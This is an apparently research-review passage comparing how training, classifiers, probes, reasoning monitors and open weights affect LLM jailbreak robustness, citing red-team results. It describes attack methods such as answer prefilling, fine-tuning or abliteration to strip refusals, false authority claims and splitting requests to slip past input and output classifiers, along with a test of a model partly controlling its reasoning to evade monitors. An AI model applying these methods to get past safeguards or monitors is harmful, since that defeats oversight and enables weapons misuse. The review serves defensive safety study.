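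Deeper refusals may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could switch to harmful content even after many tokens of refusing. They conclude that a model needs to learn to recover at any point in a response. This attack requires control over the model's response, which anyone running an open-weight model has and most users of a hosted chatbot lack.

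Researchers disagree about how far the problem persists in newer models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work as its evidence. Its method has the model assess the request and reach an explicit decision before responding, which spreads the effect of training across that assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that training a model to reason about safety changes its behaviour throughout its response to a harmful request, with little change on ordinary tasks. Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on Claude or Grok because they don't have the base models, so nobody has shown publicly that Claude's refusals are deeper than Grok's.

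*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a model writes more of a harmful answer, its internal state increasingly marks the content as harmful. This fits FAR.AI's finding that weak models can identify harmful requests, and suggests that some jailbreaks succeed because the model identifies the harm but doesn't refuse.

### Training against live attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist the attacks that work. OpenAI has combined this with the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The model provider's system message ranks first, followed by instructions from the application developer, instructions from the user, and material that tools return, such as web pages. If the provider's message forbids help with making viruses more dangerous, a user can't lift the ban by claiming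 to have permission.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule exactly. The set of acceptable responses starts as every possible response, and each instruction narrows it, in order from the most trusted source to the least. The model ignores any instruction that would leave no acceptable response.

The OpenAI team trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow this rule under attack. They wrote simple tasks that a program could grade, such as keeping a password secret or always including a certain word. A second AI model without safety training played the attacker. It wrote a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked instruction, saw whether it worked, and kept revising until it chose to stop or ran out of tries. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the resulting attack. As GPT-5-Mini improved, the attacker had to find attacks that were harder to resist.

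The team left out requests for dangerous content, because a simple program cannot reliably grade them, but the training still helped with safety:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against human attackers who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe responses with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
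| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The most relevant result is that failures against human attackers fell by about two-thirds. The comparison uses the same model before and after training, so a difference in ability or company policy can't explain the improvement. But most of these tests concern conflicting instructions in general, not weapons, and the improved model still failed about one time in eight against adaptive human attackers. The training also made the model somewhat less appealing in ordinary chat.

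Other researchers have tried to train models not to rely on surface features of harmful requests. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), this approach raised the average share of attacks that small reasoning models resisted from 82.7% to 91.7% with example-based training, and from 92.7% to 97.7% with reinforcement learning. The training did not include the kinds of attacks used in the test, so the models had learned something more general than a list of known tricks.

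### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers. In principle, this addresses mismatched generalization. A model that works out what a request would enable should be able to refuse a harmful request even when it is written in a style the model has never seen, whereas a model that has only learned from examples of refusals may not.

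Deliberative alignment made two small models more resistant to jailbreaks, but one improved much more than the other. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested them against an adaptive attack in which another AI model kept revising its prompt. Compared with ordinary instruction training, deliberative alignment cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 88% to 68% on a Llama model with 1 billion. Both had learned by imitating the reasoning of larger models, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model that its developer trained directly.

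OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b received both deliberative alignment and instruction-hierarchy training, but it can still be jailbroken. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined familiar techniques that had little effect individually, and the combinations often worked. They used only 70 prompts, so their exact success rates mean little, but FAR.AI's jailbreaks also combine several techniques. If safety training teaches a model to resist each technique separately, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to cover.

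Developers can also let a model reason for longer when it answers. Timm and colleagues say this generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to notice a deceptive framing and a monitor has more reasoning to inspect. They also recommend deliberative alignment and instruction-hierarchy training.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, present evidence against the idea that reasoning itself leads to safer decisions. For each of four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with up to 88% accuracy, so the outcome was largely determined before the model wrote any visible reasoning.

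Ri and colleagues tested whether later reasoning could still change the outcome by keeping the first 20% of a model's reasoning and having it produce several final answers from there. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The researchers also compared each model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer in general, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse. Several safety methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly increased over-refusal.

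These findings come from fairly small models, and the largest closed models may use their reasoning more effectively. Still, the findings weaken the claim that more reasoning is a reliable defence. A model that writes at length about safety policy may only be justifying a decision it has already made.

### Determined attackers still get through

The main objection to the training explanation is that no developer has trained a model that holds up against determined attackers. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and in 2023 every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But other kinds of attack still worked, and as a side effect of the training, Claude also refused a harmless request that used the same role-play framing.

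Newer Claude models are far more resistant, but the pattern is similar. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models with automated attacks that pursued 7,826 harmful goals. Static attacks that obscure the wording almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. The two kinds of attack used on all three models had a success rate of 2.7% against Claude Fable 5, 5.8% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so progress in training doesn't necessarily make each new model harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers may also have affected these figures.

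It is also unclear which training choices separate the most resistant models from the least resistant. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models, found that size did not predict robustness, and described the relationship between training method and robustness as poorly understood.

Filters, a natural response to the objection, have their own weaknesses. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can often bypass text filters through obfuscation or indirect phrasing. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that filters can also miss messages that only a more capable model can read. If a provider or the person running a downloaded model leaves filters out, trained refusal may be the only protection.

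This makes good training necessary, but it does not prove that training caused the hundredfold gap on FAR.AI's leaderboard. In the before-and-after experiments, which mostly tested small models against particular attacks, better training made attacks succeed 1.3 to 15 times less often. Given FAR.AI's 75% threshold, improvements of that size could still reduce the number of universal jailbreaks from hundreds to zero. A direct test would be to run the same attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their filters switched off.

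## Filters and monitors around the model as the explanation

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol run behind several layers of filters and monitors. Timm and colleagues suggest that these layers are the main reason FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either model. They credit more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, which began when Anthropic put its new classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with layered monitoring that July.

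### Blocked requests and universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's figures support this view. It tested four models in five domains, for a total of 20 combinations. The table sorts these by how often the model's API blocked harmful requests that used no jailbreak, before the model wrote anything.

| Share of plain requests the API blocked | Combinations of model and domain | Combinations where random search found a universal jailbreak |
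|---|---|---|
| 82% or more | 9 | 0 |
| 39% or less | 11 | 8 |

The three lightly filtered combinations without a universal jailbreak all belong to GPT-5.6 Sol, in the chemical, radiological and nuclear, and explosives domains.

The contrast between biology and the other domains on Gemini and Grok, described earlier, is more informative than this table because the company and the model stay the same. Grok shows a similar contrast between versions. Timm and colleagues report that ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. Better general training would probably have helped in those domains too. SpaceXAI may have strengthened a biology filter, although extra refusal training on biology alone would look the same from outside.

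As with better training, even a modest filter could produce a zero on this leaderboard. If it blocked 30% of the answers to an attack that otherwise always worked, the attack's success rate would fall to 70%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

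1. **Written rules.** Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content it allows and forbids. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifiers would block far more harmless chemistry.
2. **Synthetic training data.** A model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, together with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Another model invents new attacks, and contractors supply harmless requests.
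3. **An input classifier.** Anthropic trains a language model on this data to label each request as allowed or forbidden. It also trains the model to block requests that try to set up a code for the answer, because a coded answer might get past the next classifier.
4. **An output classifier.** While Claude writes, another model estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the response midway.

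The output classifier must judge an answer before it is finished. Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. Anthropic trains the classifier to predict that label from the first token, then from the first two, and so on. In use, a single high estimate of harm stops the answer permanently. Anthropic therefore moves gradually during training from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. This teaches the classifier to give a high estimate only when it has good evidence that the whole answer will be harmful.

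The written rules also make the filters quick to adapt. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without retraining Claude itself.

### Success rates with and without the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used techniques they had kept out of the training data. The company's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers therefore let through about one in twenty of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone.

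A separate comparison shows what each layer added. The researchers took a sample of prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier prototype, and ran them against different versions of the system:

| Version of the system | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no training to refuse | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
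| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference here, while the two classifiers together cut the attackers' success rate by a factor of 28. This is some of the clearest evidence for the filter explanation, but it comes from a 2024 model and an unusual set of prompts. The attackers often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which is probably why even the model with no training to refuse gave harmful answers only 16% of the time. Newer models may also refuse disguised requests much more reliably.

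### Months of paid attacks and a week of public ones

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack the prototype, of whom about 183 were active, and offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In nine reports, a jailbreak met that standard for more than six questions, but Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied, because they were long or only loosely related to the harmful goal.

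The prototype was far too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The software around the classifiers also weakened their protection by sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the text. This delay explained one report that first looked like a universal jailbreak.

The defence did less well in a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000.

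The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer contained enough detail, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found. Even so, skilled outsiders found a reusable way past the classifiers within a week.

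### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) traces many of the remaining failures to the use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Neither classifier checks the request and the answer together. An attacker can therefore scatter a request through harmless material so that the input looks innocent, or get an answer that makes sense only to someone who has read the request.

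Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking it together with the answer as Claude writes. This gave better protection but needed about 50% more computing power than the two separate classifiers. The team reduced the computing power needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more computing power. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it only triggers a second check and never blocks anything itself. In this version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

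The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a very simple calculation on the model's activations. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

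Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The team averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also gave the most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest. Harmful answers often begin with harmless sentences, and training the probe to label those sentences as harmful would teach it to flag ordinary text.

If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The whole system used about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier.

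Paid attackers tried to break each version. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
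| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payment rules along the way.

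### OpenAI's monitoring since ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, had an early version of OpenAI's two-tier filter that covered only biological threats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the two tiers, a fast classifier and a slower reasoning model, check the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer.

OpenAI published separate test results for each layer. The model itself gave safe responses to 88% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content. The reasoning model caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version.

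In 40 hours of testing, the outside group FAR.AI still found three attacks that overcame some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. UK AISI, another outside tester, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all seven. As in the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI could read the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also gave it versions of the model with some guardrails removed and switched off certain safeguards on request.

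A company can update its filters without waiting to retrain the main model, so users can get some protection sooner. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's response team reproduces it, confirms that the monitors missed it and updates them. The team also considers retraining the main model. A company that has repeated this cycle for a year should have a much stronger system than one that has just started, even if both use the same basic design.

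OpenAI also tested its account reviews on two days of red-team traffic. Automated checks flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and the reviewers banned the accounts. Real attackers may be harder to keep out. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that people can easily buy new accounts from resellers. He suggested requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 for access to the newest models, so that each ban would cost the attacker money.

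For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the activation monitoring described earlier and automated checks for suspicious patterns across several conversations. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. But without the full set of safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, so most of GPT-5.6's new protection seems to have come from the system around the model.

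OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for the model. Filters are a plausible reason here too, especially since OpenAI's API blocked 88% of FAR.AI's plain cyber requests. But OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks, and a 41% failure rate across many attacks doesn't mean that any one of them would reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

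OpenAI has since put more work into the model itself. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the same cyber tests. OpenAI has also trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which makes the model's training harder to separate from the surrounding system.

### Why companies monitor reasoning

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that if he could keep only one layer of defense, he would probably monitor the model's reasoning and answers together. He said FAR.AI can usually jailbreak a model, but "it's really hard to get it to shut up" about the harmful thing it is about to do. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, partly because this gives the monitor more text to check.

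UK AISI tested whether monitors could catch GPT-5.6 Sol secretly doing something unwanted during a legitimate task. OpenAI reports that monitors that could read the model's reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions. The tests covered the model's own misconduct, not jailbreaks by users, so they support Gleave's point only indirectly. UK AISI also found that Sol could partly control what it wrote in its reasoning, but not enough to defeat the monitors. Reasoning monitors may become less useful if later models get better at this.

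### Google's and SpaceXAI's filters

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that every developer FAR.AI has examined uses some layered defence, but that the number and quality of the layers vary a lot. Google's and SpaceXAI's block rates suggest that both companies concentrate on biology.

Gemini and Grok both had a block rate of zero for cyber requests, which doesn't prove that they have no filter there. The models themselves refused nearly all of these requests, so a filter that checks only answers would have had almost nothing to block. But if Google or SpaceXAI did run output filters on cyber content, those filters failed to stop many of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks.

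Gleave says the coverage is uneven because all the developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year of testing and repair to become reliable. Biology also has a clearer boundary between harmless and dangerous questions than chemistry does.

### How much a second layer adds

The appeal of several layers comes from multiplication. Suppose an attack gets past the model's trained refusal one time in 20 and past a filter one time in 20. If the failures are independent, it gets past both one time in 400:

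1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

Independence means that an attack's success against the model tells us nothing about its chance against the filter. In general, the second number should be the filter's failure rate on the attacks that have already beaten the model:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model failed)

If the filter misses half of those attacks, the combined rate is one in 40. If it misses all of them, the rate is one in 20, the same as without the filter.

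A model and its filter can fail on the same attacks even when neither affects the other. Suppose 5% of attacks use an unusual disguise, which the model and the filter each miss 81% of the time, and each misses only 1% of the other attacks. Each layer then fails on one attack in 20 overall, but both fail on about one in 30, because most of each layer's failures come from the same disguised attacks. An attacker who notices this will use the disguise every time and get past both layers about two times in three.

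The benefit of each new layer can shrink. In a comparison by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, adding the input classifier cut the success rate from 14% to 2%, leaving about one in seven of the successful attacks. Adding the output classifier cut it from 2% to 0.5%, leaving one in four. The output classifier faced a smaller and probably harder set of attacks.

When filters run in a cascade, their combined catch rate is the product of their individual catch rates. In ChatGPT Agent, the reasoning model examines a message only if the fast classifier has first recognised it as biology, so a failure at either stage lets the message through. With OpenAI's figures, the two stages together would catch 96% × 84%, or about 80%, and miss about 20%. If the model itself gives an unsafe response 12% of the time and the failures are independent, about 2.4% of attempts would get through. Multiplying all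 three failure rates would wrongly give 0.08%. The 2.4% is only an illustration, since OpenAI measured the layers on different sets of prompts and the system checks a conversation at several points.

### Why layers often fail together

Filters are usually language models too, so they can share the main model's weaknesses. Many of FAR.AI's successful attacks resemble social engineering, such as a false claim to professional authority. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he was not very surprised when this worked on a chatbot, which has learned to follow arguments in a conversation. He was more surprised that it also worked on some of the separate safeguards. A single persuasive message may get past both the model and its filters.

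Probes also depend on the main model, because they read its activations. An attack that changes those activations so that a harmful request looks harmless may mislead both the model and the probe. Gleave worries that the industry's move towards probes, which are popular because they take little compute, makes defences more alike.

Anthropic's measurements are more reassuring on this point. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers. So a probe can add variety to a system that already filters text. But the comparison did not measure how often the probe and Claude's own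 trained refusal fail together, which is Gleave's concern.

He thinks almost any layer could catch 80% or more of attacks if a company builds it well, and that each additional layer would add less. He would prefer a few strong layers to many weak ones.

### Narrow coverage and persistent attackers

Filters cover only the subjects their developers have chosen, and extending one to a new subject takes new rules, training data and testing. In cybersecurity, a very cautious filter would also block requests from programmers who pay for the models.

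Adaptive attackers have still beaten strong filters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

A filter may reduce the harm even when an attack gets past it, because the heavy disguise needed to evade it can make the model perform worse. When Anthropic applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Developers can't count on this effect, however. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found the loss of ability disappears as models become more capable.

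Filters also don't easily explain GPT-5.6 Sol's zeros in its three lightly filtered domains, where trained refusal may account for much of the resistance. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the best of the models FAR.AI has tested without outside safeguards have become hard to jailbreak.

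## Public weights as the explanation

Publishing a model's weights leaves it with only its trained refusals for protection, and an attacker can remove those too. Publication therefore limits how robust a model can be, which is one explanation for weak robustness. But robustness also varies widely among open-weight models and among closed-weight ones.

### What an attacker gains from holding the weights

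The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) points out in its summary of tests on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. They need no special skill to leave out the filters.

Removing refusals takes a little more work. An attacker can fine-tune the model on a small set of examples in which it complies, or use abliteration, which alters the model's internals to suppress refusals. Both methods require few resources because the model already has the knowledge the attacker wants. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact and adds only a thin "wrapper" around them. A little more training can then revive an ability that safety training seemed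 to have removed.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can also write the opening of its answer, which is where Llama 2's refusals were weak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of this kind of attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, and on up to 99.4% when the testers started every answer with the same short opening.

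A developer can't patch downloaded copies of a model, so a jailbreak that works on them today will keep working. Attackers can also practise in private, where no provider sees their failed attempts or bans their accounts. They share what they learn, too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking.

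Hardware is still an obstacle for the largest models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which could add filters. A serious attacker could instead rent servers or use a smaller model.

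### Three quick attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. FAR.AI then tried three kinds of attack, none of which needs expertise in machine learning. *Security Stress Test* gives these results:

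| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public for an earlier model | 100% | about 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message |
| Writing the opening of the answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the response |

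No attack fell below 98% in any domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The near-perfect success rates are better evidence about how much DeepSeek did to prevent jailbreaks than about the limits of open-weight models in general. The testers reached the model through DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could have run filters. The public jailbreak had circulated on social media since the time of DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to resist it before release, or blocked it on the company's servers afterwards. FAR.AI presents the result as a warning about open-weight releases, and that warning does apply to downloaded copies.

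### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for public jailbreaks, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. It also says CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the companies' APIs, though this can only be true of the open-weight models.

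One of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has public weights, so the gap isn't simply between open and closed models. If the 8% is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three refused everything. Even 32% would be about a third of DeepSeek's rate.

CAISI's next test of this kind, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), used 30 requests for help with hacking, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and ran them without added filters, while GPT-5.5 and several Claude Opus models kept the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

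GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests even under the best jailbreak, which also tended to make the model's answers less detailed. CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which also lacked filters. So training can considerably affect resistance to jailbreaks even when the weights are public, at least against attackers who only write prompts.

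However, the protection had a large gap. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) but weren't framed as openly malicious. This may help explain why hackers found the model easy to use despite its good results on malicious requests. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. Because CAISI left the trained refusals in place, it treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

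The evidence on Moonshot's other models concerns ability more than jailbreaks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests run shortly before Moonshot was due to publish that model's weights. The institutes asked Kimi K3 to develop exploits and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

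The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average, but the institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test therefore can't show how Kimi K3's safeguards compare with theirs. CAISI also evaluated an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for ability and political censorship, but reported no jailbreak tests.

### UK AISI's comparison of open and closed systems

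UK AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak for different systems. The tests differed in the developer, the subject of the requests and whether the weights were public.

Open-weight models were jailbroken much faster than well-defended closed ones. But closed models from less careful providers were jailbroken about as quickly as open-weight models, and so were some well-defended models on less protected subjects.

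UK AISI's 40-fold figure comes from two tests, both on biological misuse. Experts broke one leading system in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public, while the other took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. A developer that keeps its weights private can aim for the longer time, but keeping them private is not enough to achieve it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

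If trained refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to make sure the model lacks dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the full text, and others on a version with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

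The filtering could use two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of words associated with the dangerous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training passed this way.
2. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents. It removed those that seemed to contain relevant knowledge and kept harmless biology.

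The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter omitted the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions that are harmless themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (each one an adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens of this text. That was more than ten times what the best competing methods withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

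This is the strongest evidence that an open-weight developer can do something lasting. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, so a well-funded attacker who could find or write enough suitable material might go further. The models were also small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version answered about half of the public four-option test questions correctly, compared with a quarter for random guessing. A frontier model has learned much more general biology and might infer some of what the filter removed.

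Another weakness, which is easier to exploit, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. The filter removes that information from the model's stored knowledge, but not the model's ability to read a document and apply it.

Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology sits in specialised texts, while hacking draws on the same understanding of software that makes a model good at programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot nonetheless filtered out hacking data before it released the model's weights.

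Whatever hacking data Moonshot removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was at the level of the closed-weight frontier a few months earlier. The test doesn't show that removing the data had no effect, because Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even better with it.

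### Training that resists later changes

Developers can also try to make safety training harder to undo. One method, circuit breaking, targets the model's activations. Suppose that *a* is the list of activations a harmful example originally produces, and *a′* the list it produces after training. Circuit breaking pushes the model towards

a · a′ = 0

which means that the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones. Harmless examples should produce nearly the same activations as before. The aim is to scramble the model's processing of dangerous material without affecting anything else.

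In latent adversarial training, a program alters the model's internal activations during training to bring out unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave safely despite these changes. This prepares it for changes to its internals as well as for unusual prompts.

By 2025, neither approach had held up well. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. They left out a related method, TAR, because it needed a lot of computation and, in earlier tests, had struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent.

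Circuit breaking was more useful in combination with filtered data, because filtering makes it hard to teach the model dangerous knowledge and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use such knowledge when someone supplies it. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model first and then give it the dangerous documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried resisted both steps together.

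### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also accept that attackers will remove the safeguards and ask how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in two subjects:

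- **Biology:** They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them, with access to web browsing.
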